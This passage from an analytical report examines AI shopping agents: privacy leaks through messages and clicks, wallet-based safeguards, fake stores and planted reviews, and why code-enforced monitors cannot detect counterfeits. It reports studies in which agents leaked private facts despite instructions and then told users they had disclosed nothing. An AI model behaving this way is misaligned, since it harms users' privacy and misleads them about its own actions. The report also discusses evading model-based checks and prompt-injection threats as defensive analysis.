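which is 0 for pure chance and 1 for certainty. With an agent built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the advantage was 0.56, so the guesses were right 78% of the time. Adding a privacy instruction to the agent's prompt didn't help (0.62).

In conversations where a separate judge model found no disclosed secrets, the store's advantage was still 0.23, or 0.29 with the privacy instruction. After one user described a spouse's gender transition, the agent told the store that the customer "is going through a personal transition", a paraphrase that a filter searching for the original words would miss.

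He and colleagues then trained the agent to act the same way whichever private facts it held. They used a harder store, where the assistant recommended a product only after hearing half of the requirements. The advantage fell from 0.81 to 0.03, and task success rose from 58.6% to 83.8%. Training for task success alone achieved 87.7% but increased the advantage to 0.91. In this simulation, the privacy training therefore lowered task success by about four percentage points compared with training for success alone. The store's assistant asked a scripted question, but a real assistant could keep probing.

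### What clicks reveal

An agent can disclose a fact without typing it, for example by choosing a filter labelled "diabetic footwear". Roh and colleagues measured disclosure through both typed text and actions, using 180 shopping requests on the live Amazon and eBay sites. They ran each request with two agent programs and three OpenAI models, for a total of 1,080 runs, and used another model to judge each action. They reported that agents overshared five times as much through actions as through typed text.

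That ratio comes from GPT-4o browsing Amazon with Browser-Use, a program that lets a model operate a browser. It counts only facts that appeared explicitly, for example in a search or on a button. With the same setup, the results differ on eBay or when the count includes facts the site could infer.

| Oversharing events, GPT-4o with Browser-Use | Amazon | eBay |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit, through actions | 905 | 28 |
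| Explicit, through typed text | 182 | 58 |
| Implied, through actions | 45 | 58 |
| Implied, through typed text | 325 | 62 |

Whether an agent leaks more personal data through its actions or its typed text depends on the site. When implied facts are included, actions leaked more than typed text on Amazon (950 to 507) but less on eBay (86 to 120). In the simulated store that He and colleagues built, nearly all the leakage came from chat messages.

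Some of these events are also debatable. One user wanted glucose test strips that would sync with a phone over Bluetooth. The researchers classed this preference as irrelevant to finding affordable strips, so they counted clicking on a Bluetooth product as oversharing. Many shoppers would say the agent had followed their wishes.

*AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) removed much of this ambiguity. In each session, the agent first read a private fact on one website, such as the user's membership of a trade union. It then did a task on a second site that offered an option matching each possible fact and a general option that worked equally well. The user had told the agent not to give personal details to any website. The experiment covered 20 kinds of private fact, six models and 9,760 sessions, including control sessions in which the agent skipped the first site.

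Agents chose a given option 61.1% of the time when they had read the fact it matched, and 1.2% of the time when they had read a different fact. In control sessions, they chose the general option 87.2% of the time, so most had no difficulty finding it.

These two rates show how much one click can tell a site. Suppose 5% of visitors belong to a certain union, everyone else belongs to another group on the menu, and all of them use such agents. When an agent clicks that union's option, the probability that its user is a member is

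(0.05 × 0.611) / (0.05 × 0.611 + 0.95 × 0.012) ≈ 73%

The site's estimate has risen from 5% to 73% without the site asking a question. This is only an illustration, because the rates are averages over very different secrets. Agents rarely revealed which bank or health provider a user had, but they often revealed occupations, subscription tiers and account settings.

In 1,383 sessions, the agent wrote in its notes that it wouldn't share a secret it had learned, but then leaked it in 56.7% of them. After 34.5% of all leaks, the agent told the user that it had disclosed no personal details, so a shopper who reads only the agent's report may never learn of the leak.

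The websites in this experiment were simple and fictional, and the general option was always as good as the specific one. In a real shop, the "diabetic footwear" filter may well find better shoes. Alavi and Nozari similarly argue that buyers' spending limits leak as a by-product of helpful personalisation, so instructions to be discreet can't fully prevent these leaks.

### Keeping data out of the agent's hands

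Software outside the model can withhold personal data whatever the agent decides. A wallet could hold the shopper's details and fill in only the fields on a fixed list, such as name and delivery address. It could also supply a masked email address that forwards to the real one and a payment token in place of the card number.

| Control | What it keeps from the seller | What the seller can still get |
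|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of fields | Date of birth, identity numbers and other unlisted details, whatever reason the seller gives | Listed details that this order doesn't need |
| Masked email address | The real address, and an easy way to match customers between shops | Name and delivery address, which also identify the customer |
| Payment token | The card number | What the shopper bought, when and for how much |
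| Approved web addresses for personal data | Nothing, if the seller is approved; it blocks imitators and other unlisted sites | Everything the agent enters |
| Removing background facts before the agent starts | Facts the agent never receives | Facts left in, and inferences from the request |

The fixed list works only if the agent can't get the same data elsewhere. An agent logged in to the shopper's email or store accounts can copy a date of birth from there into a form, so the wallet has to check everything the agent submits, including text the agent typed itself.

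In Cheong and colleagues' tests, checking data just before submission worked much better than instructions. Agents with explicit rules about what they could access and submit completed only 30% of tasks and disclosed unauthorised data in 77% of those. A check that removed unauthorised content eliminated over 96% of these disclosures without lowering task success further.

Checking the destination is a good job for code, because a wallet can compare web addresses without a model. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi et al., 2026) tested seven models on phishing pages, and every model submitted account data to some of them. When a user had asked the agent to sign in, giving it the genuine addresses and telling it to verify them reduced both leaks and wrongly abandoned tasks for most models.

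Masked addresses and tokens don't make a shopper anonymous. *WebPII* (Zhao, 2026) cites a study in which the merchant and date of four card transactions were enough to identify 90% of 1.1 million people. Order numbers, delivery dates and gift messages can identify people too.

Experiments differ on whether removing background facts reduces task success. Roh and colleagues found that it raised success by as much as 17.9 percentage points. In He and colleagues' harder store, a published method for filtering the agent's input cut the advantage to 0.01, but task success fell from 58.6% to 35.2%. The outcomes probably differ because Roh and colleagues had already labelled which facts each task needed and checked the results by hand. The filter had to identify those facts without labels, and probably removed details that the store's assistant needed.

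### Free text and unnecessary fields

A list of permitted fields doesn't control what the agent writes in a message box. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 246 tasks on copies of a shop, a discussion forum and a software-development site. In 22 of 42 tasks that used the shop's contact form, at least one model included sensitive information that the message didn't need. This happened in only one of 26 tasks that involved finding a product and adding it to a wish list. Privacy instructions with worked examples reduced the contact-form figure to 16. The models also seemed more careful when asked whether a disclosure was acceptable than when doing the task.

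A wallet could block message boxes entirely, or allow only set phrases such as "leave at the back door". This would stop an agent from explaining that it is returning shoes because chemotherapy has made the shopper's feet swell. It would also stop the shopper from sending a gift message or describing a fault that the set phrases don't cover. Software that finds personal data can catch a card number in a message, but it can't tell whether a seller needs to know about the chemotherapy.

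An agent has the same difficulty deciding whether a field is necessary. A company delivering a sofa may need a phone number to arrange a time, but a shop posting socks usually doesn't. An asterisk marking a field as compulsory doesn't show that the seller needs the information, because the seller chooses which fields to mark. A seller can also label a box "delivery reference" and ask for a date of birth in the small print beneath it.

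A software interface with a fixed set of order fields would prevent sellers from adding their own, but somebody has to choose the fields, and unusual orders won't fit them. The wallet could instead refuse to fill in any unlisted field without asking the shopper. That is safe, but it interrupts the shopper for honest requests as well as dishonest ones.

Cheong and colleagues could measure unauthorised disclosure because they had built an honest version of each form, which showed what the task required. When a shopper's wallet meets an unfamiliar shop's form, it has no honest version to compare it with. If a mattress company says it needs a date of birth to calculate delivery, the wallet can withhold the date, but it can't tell whether the company really needs it.

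## False information passed on to the shopper

An agent can harm a shopper without spending their money or giving away their data. Suppose a shopper asks where to buy a pair of boots, and the agent names a store that imitates the brand's official store. The shopper pays $150 there with their own card and receives nothing. The spending cap and merchant allowlist did not apply because the agent did not make the payment.

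A misinformed choice is a decision a shopper makes because an agent passed on a false claim from a page, review or advertisement. Unlike the harm from an agent itself buying a counterfeit or overpaying, this harm would have happened even if the agent had no means of payment, as in the case of the boots. In the loss formula, N covers both the false belief and any money the shopper then pays.

### Three decisions based on false advice

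The fake boot store is the first case of this harm. An allowlist doesn't restrict the shopper's own card. A blocked payment could even lead to the harm, if the agent then gives the shopper a link to finish the order themselves.

In the second case, the shopper rejects a good product. A kettle costs $70, and the shopper would value it at $100. A competitor has planted reviews claiming that it leaks, and the agent repeats the false claim to the shopper. The shopper buys another $70 kettle, which they value at $80, so they gain $10 instead of $30. The second kettle is genuine and fairly priced, so the shopper has neither received a misdescribed product nor overpaid. They will probably never discover the $20 loss.

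The third case need not involve a purchase. A shopper asks whether a container they already own can go in the microwave, and the agent repeats the seller's false claim that it is microwave-safe. A fire could cost the shopper far more than the $12 they may have paid for the container.

### How false claims get into an agent's answer

A few fake reviews can change a product's rating considerably. If a kettle has 40 honest reviews averaging 4.6 stars, ten fake one-star reviews lower its average to about 3.9. An agent that reports "3.9 stars, with several complaints about leaks" has summarised the page accurately. A person reading the reviews might notice that all ten complaints appeared in the same week and used similar wording, but the summary omits both details.

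Agents can also give a rare complaint too much weight. *GEO Experiment*, by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, reports that AI answers about the agency highlighted its only bad review in 24 years. Nobody planted that review, but a planted one could get the same prominence.

An agent may repeat a seller's health or safety claim without naming the source. If it says "this cream treats eczema" instead of "the seller says this cream treats eczema", the claim sounds like something the agent has established. Shoppers often can't tell whether a cream works even after using it (a "credence quality"), so they may not discover the error.

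Some companies write pages to influence AI recommendations, a practice called generative engine optimisation (GEO). Much of this is ordinary marketing, such as a clear list of specifications, but the same methods can spread false claims. Unlike prompt injection, a false article can mislead a model without containing any instructions to it. Visa's *Agentic Commerce* (2025) warns that fraudsters are adapting these methods to steer shopping agents to scam sites, though it doesn't measure how often they succeed.

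In *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, the marketing-software company Ahrefs tested such pages with an invented brand. Some assistants relied on a fake investigation on the publishing site Medium over the brand's own FAQ. Microsoft's Copilot mixed details from several false sources, while ChatGPT cited the official answers most of the time. Claude correctly responded that the brand didn't exist. According to ConsumerAffairs (2026), the marketing agency Fractl reported in September that AI models recommended its fictional company in up to 100% of test runs.

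Honest sellers may feel pressure to use these methods too. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, describe earlier research in which crafted pages made commercial search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit competing ones. Each seller had a reason to join in, but as more did, the assistants recommended all the products less often.

An agent's short answer can also leave out signs that would have warned the shopper. Tom's Guide lists several signs of a fake store, including countdown timers, a rushed checkout and almost no presence outside its own website. If an agent reduces such a store to a name, a price and a link, the shopper sees none of these signs until they open the page. The agent could avoid this by looking for the signs and reporting them.

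### What one sentence from a seller is worth

Buecheler and colleagues measured how strongly a seller's text affects recommendations. They asked a model which of two products it would recommend to a customer. The products had the same price, rating, number of ratings and specifications, but one description had an extra sentence, such as "Recommended by audio experts." The researchers then raised the price of that product in steps, up to 26%, to find the premium at which the model chose it only half the time. They call this premium the sentence's price-equivalent.

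The products were six pairs of headphones and six pairs of coffee machines. Because models tend to favour the first option they read, each product appeared equally often in each position and equally often with the extra sentence. Each condition used six product pairs, eight price levels and 24 repetitions, for 1,152 trials. The experiment had 113,472 trials in total, on seven models.

When the prices were equal, six of the conditions won at least 95% of the choices, but their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. For $139 headphones, that is a range of about $2 to $30. A shopper who followed the advice could therefore pay almost $30 extra for headphones that differed only in what the seller wrote about them.

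Part of this effect may be reasonable, because a product that 100,000 people chose could well be better. But the model couldn't check whether any of the sentences were true, so a dishonest seller could get the same advantage by inventing the number. Wording also mattered when the facts were identical. Describing a product with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and its rival with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" produced one of the largest premiums.

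The experiment tested sellers' text, not fake reviews. The models, mainly the older GPT-4o, answered with one word and couldn't look anything up. A current agent that reads independent reviews might give the sellers' sentences less weight. Buecheler and colleagues also tested Jev, a model that outputs a probability for each choice instead of text. It resisted most of the sentences but still responded to the strongest claims of popularity. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) likewise found that marketing language and claims of authority or popularity made shopping recommendations less reliable.

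### Safety advice in ShoppingComp

An agent that knows a product's dangers could correct a seller's false safety claim. *ShoppingComp* (Tou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models notice such dangers. The team, at TikTok's owner ByteDance, worked with 35 experts to write 145 shopping questions. Of these, 48 contained a safety trap, such as installing an appliance unsafely or using a skincare product in a way that irritates the skin. To pass, an answer had to recognise the danger and respond appropriately, for example with a warning or a safer alternative.

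The models could search the web and read pages. Most of them answered each question five times, and another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded the answers.

| Who answered | Safety questions passed |
|---|---|
| Human experts | 77.1% |
| Human annotators | 60.4% |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 37.9% |
| GPT-5 | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% |

The best system missed more than 60% of the traps. The tested assistants date from 2025 or earlier. The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 suggests that current models may do better, although GPT-5.2 did no better than GPT-5. The questions were harder than ordinary ones because the team removed those that most of the tested agents answered correctly.

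ShoppingComp tests whether an agent notices dangers that the shopper hasn't asked about. An agent that often misses these dangers is unlikely to reliably catch a seller who lies about them. ShoppingComp doesn't plant false claims, so it can't show how often an agent would repeat one.

The other questions asked for products that met a list of requirements. The marking model judged 91.7% of GPT-5.2's reasons for its recommendations to be valid, about the same as for the human experts (91.0%). But only 13.5% of the products GPT-5.2 named matched the verified answers, compared with 38.5% for the experts. A shopper who judged the recommendations by how well GPT-5.2 explained them would have trusted them too much.

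### Fake stores in the November 2026 news

Just before Black Friday, CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) warned that scammers were using AI to copy real stores and that shopping agents often couldn't tell the difference. Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026) gives two sets of figures behind the warning. Spokeo, a data aggregator, had found 65 stores imitating 60 brands by 15 November, but this count doesn't show how often assistants recommend them. The second set, on recommendations, comes from Podqi, which protects brands from counterfeiters and so has a commercial interest in the problem.

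Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same prepared questions about 151 brands, including where to buy a brand, whether it shipped abroad and what its regional websites were (Landymore, 2026, *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*). Two rounds of questions in September produced 6,795 answers. Perplexity showed a risky site in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%.

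*ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account. It reports that about 9% of all answers mentioned a risky site. Of those answers, 57% recommended the site, 34% listed it without comment and 9% advised against it, so about 5% of all answers recommended a risky site.

Podqi counted three kinds of site as risky: stores impersonating a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned web addresses. Shoppers can't lose money at an abandoned address unless a scammer buys it. The assistants also invented regional stores for brands that had none. These errors may have come from the model rather than a deceptive page, but a shopper who trusts the answer faces a similar risk.

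Focal News reports a much higher figure, with more than 18% of answers drawing on a "fake, infringing or invalid website". That figure may include sources an assistant used but did not show the user, but neither account explains the difference.

The risk depended heavily on the question. Risky sites appeared in 16% of answers to questions about international shipping and regional stores, and the rate for well-known brands was about half that for smaller ones. The overall rate fell from 12% to 7% between the two rounds, so the assistants may have been improving. Google and OpenAI said they were still working on accuracy and protection against deceptive sites. Perplexity pointed to its results in independent tests and acknowledged that no system is perfectly accurate.

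Netcraft, another security company, found a lower rate with different questions. Its *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports malicious links in 1.7% of 2,905 answers about the login pages of large banks and retailers. Those brands are well known, and "malicious" is a narrower category than Podqi's "risky".

Podqi's questions were not a sample of what shoppers ask, and nobody in its test bought anything, so its results don't measure how many people lost money or how often an agent would pay a fake store itself.

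ChatGPT had also recommended fake stores earlier in the year. The British shoe and handbag retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, and after its new owner, Next, closed its website, scammers set up copies. Futurism reports that ChatGPT recommended fake sites to someone who asked for popular Russell & Bromley bags. *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites* (Shah, 2026) reports that such sites offered discounts of up to 80%, stole payment details and delivered nothing. Ask Silver, the scam-checking service that found them, suspected that someone had deliberately planted pages for ChatGPT to find, but this is unconfirmed.

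### What the shopper could have checked

Shoppers make the final decision in all these cases, but it is fair to hold them responsible for the result only if they could realistically have discovered the error from what the agent showed them.

A shopper sent to a fake store can at least see its web address. Perplexity told users that us-stussy.com was the official site of the clothing brand Stüssy and promised "guaranteed authentic items". The real address is stussy.com. A careful shopper might notice the difference, but many real brands have regional sites, so the "us" prefix isn't obviously wrong. To find the real address, the shopper needs a source other than the assistant, such as the label on an old Stüssy shirt. Russell & Bromley no longer had an official site to compare.

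Paying through a wallet with an allowlist restores some protection, unless the shopper types in their card number when the wallet blocks the payment.

False reviews are harder to check. When an agent misled by fake reviews says that a kettle leaks, the shopper rules it out and has little reason to open the kettle's page. If they do open it, they may find the same reviews. To check the claim, they would need an independent test of that kettle, which may not exist.

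Shoppers can often check safety claims against better sources, such as the manufacturer's manual or an official recall notice, but they have to suspect a problem first. Checking also takes time. Tou and colleagues found that even experts needed many web searches to verify a product's details.

Asking a second assistant is quicker, but if its answer conflicts with the first, the shopper learns only that something may be wrong, not which answer to believe. The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026) reports that Product.ai, a startup that checks product claims, put 220 shopping questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, five times each, and that 86% of the questions produced a repeatable factual conflict.

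Agreement between assistants can also mislead shoppers, because both assistants may have read the same fake store's page. If Perplexity showed a risky site 15% of the time and ChatGPT 8%, and their errors were independent, both would do so in only 1.2% of cases. Shared sources could make the real figure much higher.

Companies often warn users to verify their assistants' answers. *Can you trust AI to recommend products?*, by the Australian consumer group CHOICE, notes such disclaimers on ChatGPT and Meta AI, but also reports that the chatbots CHOICE tested suggested some potentially dangerous products. A disclaimer under every answer doesn't help the shopper tell a bad recommendation from a good one. An agent that calls a store "official" also implies that it has already checked.

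Shoppers could judge a product claim better if the agent told them who made it and whether the agent had confirmed it. An agent could say "the seller describes this container as microwave-safe, but I found no confirmation from the manufacturer", and link to both companies' pages. The shopper would then know they were relying on the seller's claim, although they still wouldn't know whether the container was safe.

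## Why "is this listing genuine" cannot be written as a hard rule

Code can enforce a $200 cap because every order includes its price. It could refuse counterfeits just as reliably only if the order contained something that differed between a real product and a fake, and a careful counterfeiter leaves no such difference.

### The argument from identical records

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

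1. A hard rule's result depends only on the data the rule receives.
2. A genuine offer and a counterfeit offer can produce identical data.
3. Deterministic code gives the same result whenever it receives the same data.
4. When two such offers produce identical data, a hard rule therefore permits both or blocks both.

Suppose Demo Merchant, the seller in AP2's $199 sneakers example, has two pairs in stock, one from the brand and one from a counterfeiter. It would sign the same order for either pair. A rule that permits the order therefore lets the merchant ship the fake, and a rule that blocks it also prevents the sale of the genuine pair. Order numbers and timestamps vary, but they don't depend on which pair the merchant ships.

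Letting the rule use the merchant's past orders doesn't help, because that history is the same whether the merchant ships fake or genuine sneakers next. Randomness doesn't help either. A rule that blocked half of all orders at random would stop half the fakes and half the genuine sneakers.

Premises 1 and 3 follow from what a hard rule is. Premise 2 is a factual claim about a particular set of data, and it could stop being true. If the order had to include something a counterfeiter couldn't supply, such as a statement signed by the brand, the two records would differ and code could tell them apart. The argument therefore proves only that no hard rule can separate these two offers using this record.

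A rule that checks listing titles catches only careless counterfeiters. It can block a listing titled "SuperShoe replica" because that title differs from the genuine one, but a counterfeiter who loses sales to the rule can easily copy the genuine title.

### What Schneider proved about monitors

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider worked out which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and halting the program just before a violation. A system that checks an agent's payments against a spending cap is a monitor of this kind.

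Schneider defines a policy as a test on sets of executions, where an execution is a sequence of steps the program might take. A monitor sees only the steps so far in a single execution, so any policy it enforces must meet three conditions:

- Each execution passes or fails on its own, without comparison to other executions.
- Once a partial execution has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can repair it.
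- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet all three are called safety properties, meaning roughly that some specified bad thing never happens. Schneider showed that if a policy is not a safety property, no monitor of this kind can enforce exactly that policy. The result covers monitors that can only halt a program. Later researchers proved that monitors that can also insert or suppress actions can enforce somewhat more.

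AP2's budget constraint is a safety property. With a budget of $1,000, the monitor keeps a running total s and permits a payment a only if

s + a ≤ 1,000

If the agent has already spent $900, the monitor blocks the $199 sneakers. It needs no information beyond the payments themselves.

Monitors can't enforce every safety property, so the reverse of Schneider's result does not hold. "The parcel arrives within 14 days" is a safety property, because if the parcel is still missing on day 15, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. But a monitor can't enforce it, because time keeps passing after the monitor halts the program. Schneider makes the same point about a limit on how many seconds a user may wait for a computing resource.

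His own example from electronic commerce is a seller who has been paid. A monitor can forbid the seller to do anything except provide the service, but the seller can obey by doing nothing. A guarantee that the customer eventually gets the service is not a safety property, because at every moment the seller might still provide it. Sneakers that never arrive pose the same problem, since no record so far can prove that they will never come. A wallet could instead hold the money until someone confirms delivery, because it controls the payment.

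Schneider's theorem doesn't rule out a monitor that blocks counterfeits, because "the agent never pays for a counterfeit" is a safety property. It meets all three conditions, since one payment for a counterfeit breaks it, the break happens at a definite step, and nothing afterwards undoes it.

The monitor can't enforce this policy because its input doesn't show whether the sneakers are genuine. Schneider assumes that the input matches what the program really does, and leaves it to whoever builds the system to make that input correct and complete. Basin et al. (2012) restate one of his conditions as a requirement that inspecting the sequence of actions is enough to determine whether it complies. The sneaker purchase doesn't meet this requirement, because "pay Demo Merchant $199 for this product ID" is the same action whether the merchant ships a genuine pair or a counterfeit. A monitor that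 received the true origin of every pair could enforce the policy perfectly.

The theorem does apply directly to one kind of privacy leak. Schneider shows that policies on information flow, meaning what an observer can infer, fail the first condition. For example, if an agent clicks a filter labelled "diabetic footwear" only for shoppers with diabetes, the click reveals that the shopper has diabetes, but if it would click the filter for every shopper, the click reveals nothing. A monitor watching one session sees the same click in both cases, so He and colleagues, and Shahriar and colleagues, had to compare sessions with different private facts to measure such leaks. A monitor can still prevent the leak by enforcing a stricter policy, such as a ban on all optional filters, though this makes the search worse.

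### Hidden facts and unformalised facts

A language model given the sneaker order would do no better than the hard rule, because it would receive the same ID, title and price and couldn't tell from them which box the merchant will ship. If 5% of orders with this record lead to fakes, the most accurate answer anyone can give from the record is "a 5% chance". The origin of the shoes is a hidden fact, because nothing available to the agent before payment reveals it. Some facts, called credence qualities, stay hidden even after delivery.

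Other facts are visible on the page but unformalised, meaning that nobody has written a rule that recognises them. For example, a sneaker listing might read "same factory, same materials, no box or receipt, logo slightly different". Most people would conclude that the shoes are fake. A rule that blocks the word "replica" would miss this listing, and it would also block an honest seller who writes "beware of replicas". If someone added "same factory" to the blocked phrases, the seller would find another phrase.

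| Question | Type of fact | Why a hard rule fails | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two identical-looking pairs will the seller ship? | Hidden | Both produce the same record | An inspection, or the brand's records |
| Will the seller deliver at all? | Hidden | It hasn't happened yet | Holding the money until delivery |
| Does "premium leather feel" mean leather? | Unformalised | Sellers can phrase the same claim in countless ways | A careful reader |
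| Do these reviews describe this product? | Unformalised | Reviewers use their own words | A careful reader |
| Does this sofa company need a phone number? | Unformalised | The answer depends on how the company delivers | Someone who knows how deliveries work |

Falling back on a language model makes sense only for unformalised facts. A better model may understand "same factory, no box" more reliably, but it can't tell where the sneakers came from if the record doesn't include that. Hidden facts require new evidence, which an agent can sometimes find, for example by checking whether the brand's website lists the seller as a stockist. Whether a fact is hidden therefore depends on what the agent can find out before it pays.

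The identical-record argument strictly proves that no hard rule can detect a hidden fact from the available data, but for an unformalised fact the difficulty is practical. A language model with its randomness turned off can give the same answer to the same page every time, so in that narrow sense deterministic software that interprets listings already exists. A hard rule, as defined here, still can't depend on a model's output, because nobody can read the model's billions of numerical settings and work out in advance which listings it will accept, as anyone can with a $200 cap.

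People can sometimes write a hard rule for a question that once required judgment. Someone used to have to read both labels to tell whether two boxes contained the same product, but now code can compare the two barcode numbers assigned by the maker.

Schneider describes the practical difficulty in ordinary software, using an example policy that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor can enforce this only if its definition of "send" covers every way the program can send a message, including obscure ones. Programmers can at least search the system for these, but sellers can invent a new way to hint that shoes are fake whenever a rule blocks the old one.

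### Writing the missing constraints for AP2

AP2 allows new constraints, so one way to test the claim is to try writing the missing checks. Each new constraint needs a unique type, a schema that lists its data fields, and an algorithm for evaluating it. The algorithm must run in deterministic code, as AP2's existing checks do.

**Genuine.** The type and schema are easy. The constraint could be called "genuine product" and contain a brand and a model name. The algorithm is the problem, and there are several candidates:

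- Pass if the merchant's order includes the statement "genuine". This checks what the merchant claims, and a counterfeiter can make the same claim.
- Pass if the product ID is in the brand's catalogue. This confirms that the brand makes such a shoe, but a counterfeiter can copy the ID.
- Pass if the price is at least 70% of the brand's own price. This checks a clue that often accompanies fakes.
- Pass if the seller is on a list signed by the brand. This is a workable rule, but it answers a different question, namely whether the brand vouches for the seller.

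The merchant evaluates the constraints in an open checkout mandate, so a counterfeiter's own system would check whether the counterfeiter's shoes are genuine. A credential provider, such as the shopper's wallet, is more independent. But the closed payment mandate it receives identifies the payee, the amount and the means of payment, and refers to the order only by its hash. To check the product, the wallet would need more data as well as a new rule.

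A rule can test whether new goods with a maker's barcode are fairly priced by comparing the price with a benchmark. For a second-hand jacket, the rule would also need a field for condition, and it would have to assume that "light wear" means the same thing from every seller. Sellers choose those words, so an overpriced jacket can pass if its seller overstates its condition.

A wallet company could publish a table of the personal data each type of product requires. Shoes might require a name and address, wine proof of age as well, and a sofa a phone number. The algorithm would then approve an order only if the agent had submitted no other data. This is a hard rule, and it would have stopped the mattress shop from collecting a date of birth. It fails if the seller puts the product in the wrong category, as some AliExpress traders did. AP2's sample order also has no record of what the agent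 typed into forms, so the rule couldn't be applied until someone added one.

All three rules run as code, but each checks something other than what the shopper asked. The "necessary data" rule comes closest, because a person can decide in advance what data most orders need. The "genuine" rule fails most clearly, because its algorithm never receives the fact it is supposed to check.

A shopper might still sign a mandate with a "genuine product" constraint. AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires a verifier to treat any constraint it doesn't recognise as failed. The verifier returns an "unresolved constraint" error, which also covers constraints it recognises but can't verify. The purchase can then go back to the shopper for direct approval. AP2 doesn't let the verifier use a language model to decide instead. This is cautious, but the shopper now has to decide whether to approve the same title,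 price and merchant that the code couldn't judge.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection. It lists "Manipulated Discovery" as a threat, in which injected text makes the agent choose malicious products or buy badly. One protection is the merchant's signature, which protects the offer's integrity by showing that the merchant made it and nobody altered it. A counterfeiter's signature on a false offer passes the same test. The other protection is the constraints, which limit the loss from a bad purchase, but AP2 doesn't promise to prevent one.

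### A price rule as a substitute

An imperfect rule can still help a shopper if it removes enough fakes to outweigh its drawbacks. The obvious choice is a price floor, because fakes are often suspiciously cheap, like the ones Seoul's city government found.

Suppose a marketplace has 1,000 listings, of which 50 are counterfeit. A rule that blocks unusually low prices removes 30 of the counterfeits, along with 95 genuine listings that are on sale. Of the 875 listings that remain, 20 are counterfeit. The share of fakes drops from 5.0% to 2.3%, but the shopper loses access to a tenth of the genuine listings, including the best bargains.

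Counterfeiters can respond to a price floor by raising their prices. If the floor is 70% of the brand's own $199 price, or $139.30, a counterfeiter who was asking $120 can ask $140, pass the check and earn $20 more per pair.

| Situation | Counterfeits permitted | Genuine listings permitted | Counterfeit share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No price rule | 50 | 950 | 5.0% |
| Price rule, old prices | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
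| 25 blocked counterfeits raise their prices | 45 | 855 | 5.0% |
| All 30 raise their prices | 50 | 855 | 5.5% |

Once 25 of the 30 have adapted, the rule no longer reduces the share of fakes, but it still blocks 95 genuine listings. If all 30 adapt, the share is higher than with no rule, because the rule removes only genuine listings.

The general condition is simple. Let f be the share of fakes before the rule, c the fraction of fakes that pass it, and g the fraction of genuine listings that pass. The share of fakes afterwards is

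fc / (fc + (1 − f)g)

This is lower than f only when c is smaller than g, that is, when fakes pass less often than genuine goods. In the example, g stays at 0.9 while c rises from 0.4 to 0.9 and then to 1.

Whether counterfeiters adapt depends on how many shoppers use the rule. One person's private price floor won't change how anyone sets prices, so it could keep working for years. But a floor built into a wallet with millions of users would give counterfeiters a reason to learn the threshold. Those who raise their prices to meet it might lose bargain hunters, but some counterfeiters already charge full price, like the seller of the fake setting spray.

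A proxy for genuineness stays useful longer if it is hard to fake. A counterfeiter can change a price in seconds, but can get a five-year trading history only by waiting five years or by buying or hijacking an old account. A forfeitable deposit, like the one in Lei and colleagues' simulated market, is even harder to fake.

A safer substitute is a stricter policy that implies the intended one. Schneider points out that a monitor can enforce a policy this way, although the stricter policy may also forbid harmless actions. If a brand's own store never sells fakes, then "pay only the brand's store" implies "never pay for a counterfeit". In the extreme case, a rule that forbids every payment prevents counterfeit purchases but leaves the agent unable to buy anything. The price floor also blocks some genuine goods, but it isn't a stricter policy in this sense because it still lets some fakes through.

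### A model's verdict inside a hard rule

A wallet could also use a language model to score how genuine each listing seems, and code could enforce the result, for example by refusing any payment when the score is below 0.9. This can fit AP2's requirements. A separate checking service would run the model and sign the score, and the new constraint's algorithm would only verify the signature and compare two numbers.

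Enforcing the verdict in code prevents a deceived shopping agent from skipping the check or talking its way past it. It also blocks payments when the service is down and lets the wallet record every score. But it guarantees only that every payment that goes through has a score of at least 0.9. The score can still be wrong, because it depends on a model reading text that the seller wrote.

Even a model that read every listing perfectly would miss some counterfeits, because some of the relevant facts are hidden from the listing rather than just hard to formalise. Suppose that 30 of the 50 counterfeit listings contain clues in their wording or photographs, and the other 20 are exact copies of genuine pages, which no model could detect by reading them. A model that caught every clue and never rejected a genuine listing would permit 970 listings, of which 20 (2.1%) would be fake. That is slightly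 better than the price rule before anyone adapted, and the shopper keeps all 950 genuine listings.

Sellers can adapt to the model too. If a rewritten fake listing has a 10% chance of passing, and each attempt is independent, then a seller who tries 20 versions has an

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that rejects one version may reject similar ones for the same reason. The service could also limit repeated submissions. Even so, the seller needs only one version that works and can then use it for every sale.

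Developers can protect an agent's instructions more firmly than its beliefs about products. They can design it to plan its steps from the shopper's request alone and treat everything on a product page as data. Text on the page then can't add a step, such as sending the shopper's address to another site. But the agent still needs the data to choose a product, so if a page describes a plastic bag as leather, the design lets that false description into the comparison.

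### Rules and standards in law

Lawmakers face a similar choice between precise limits and general instructions. A 30-mile-an-hour speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, and a court decides afterwards what it meant in a particular case. Kaplow (1992) compared the costs of the two in *Rules Versus Standards*. Rules usually cost more to create, because someone has to work out their content in advance. With a standard, drivers and courts have to work out what it requires in each case, so it tends to cost more to apply.

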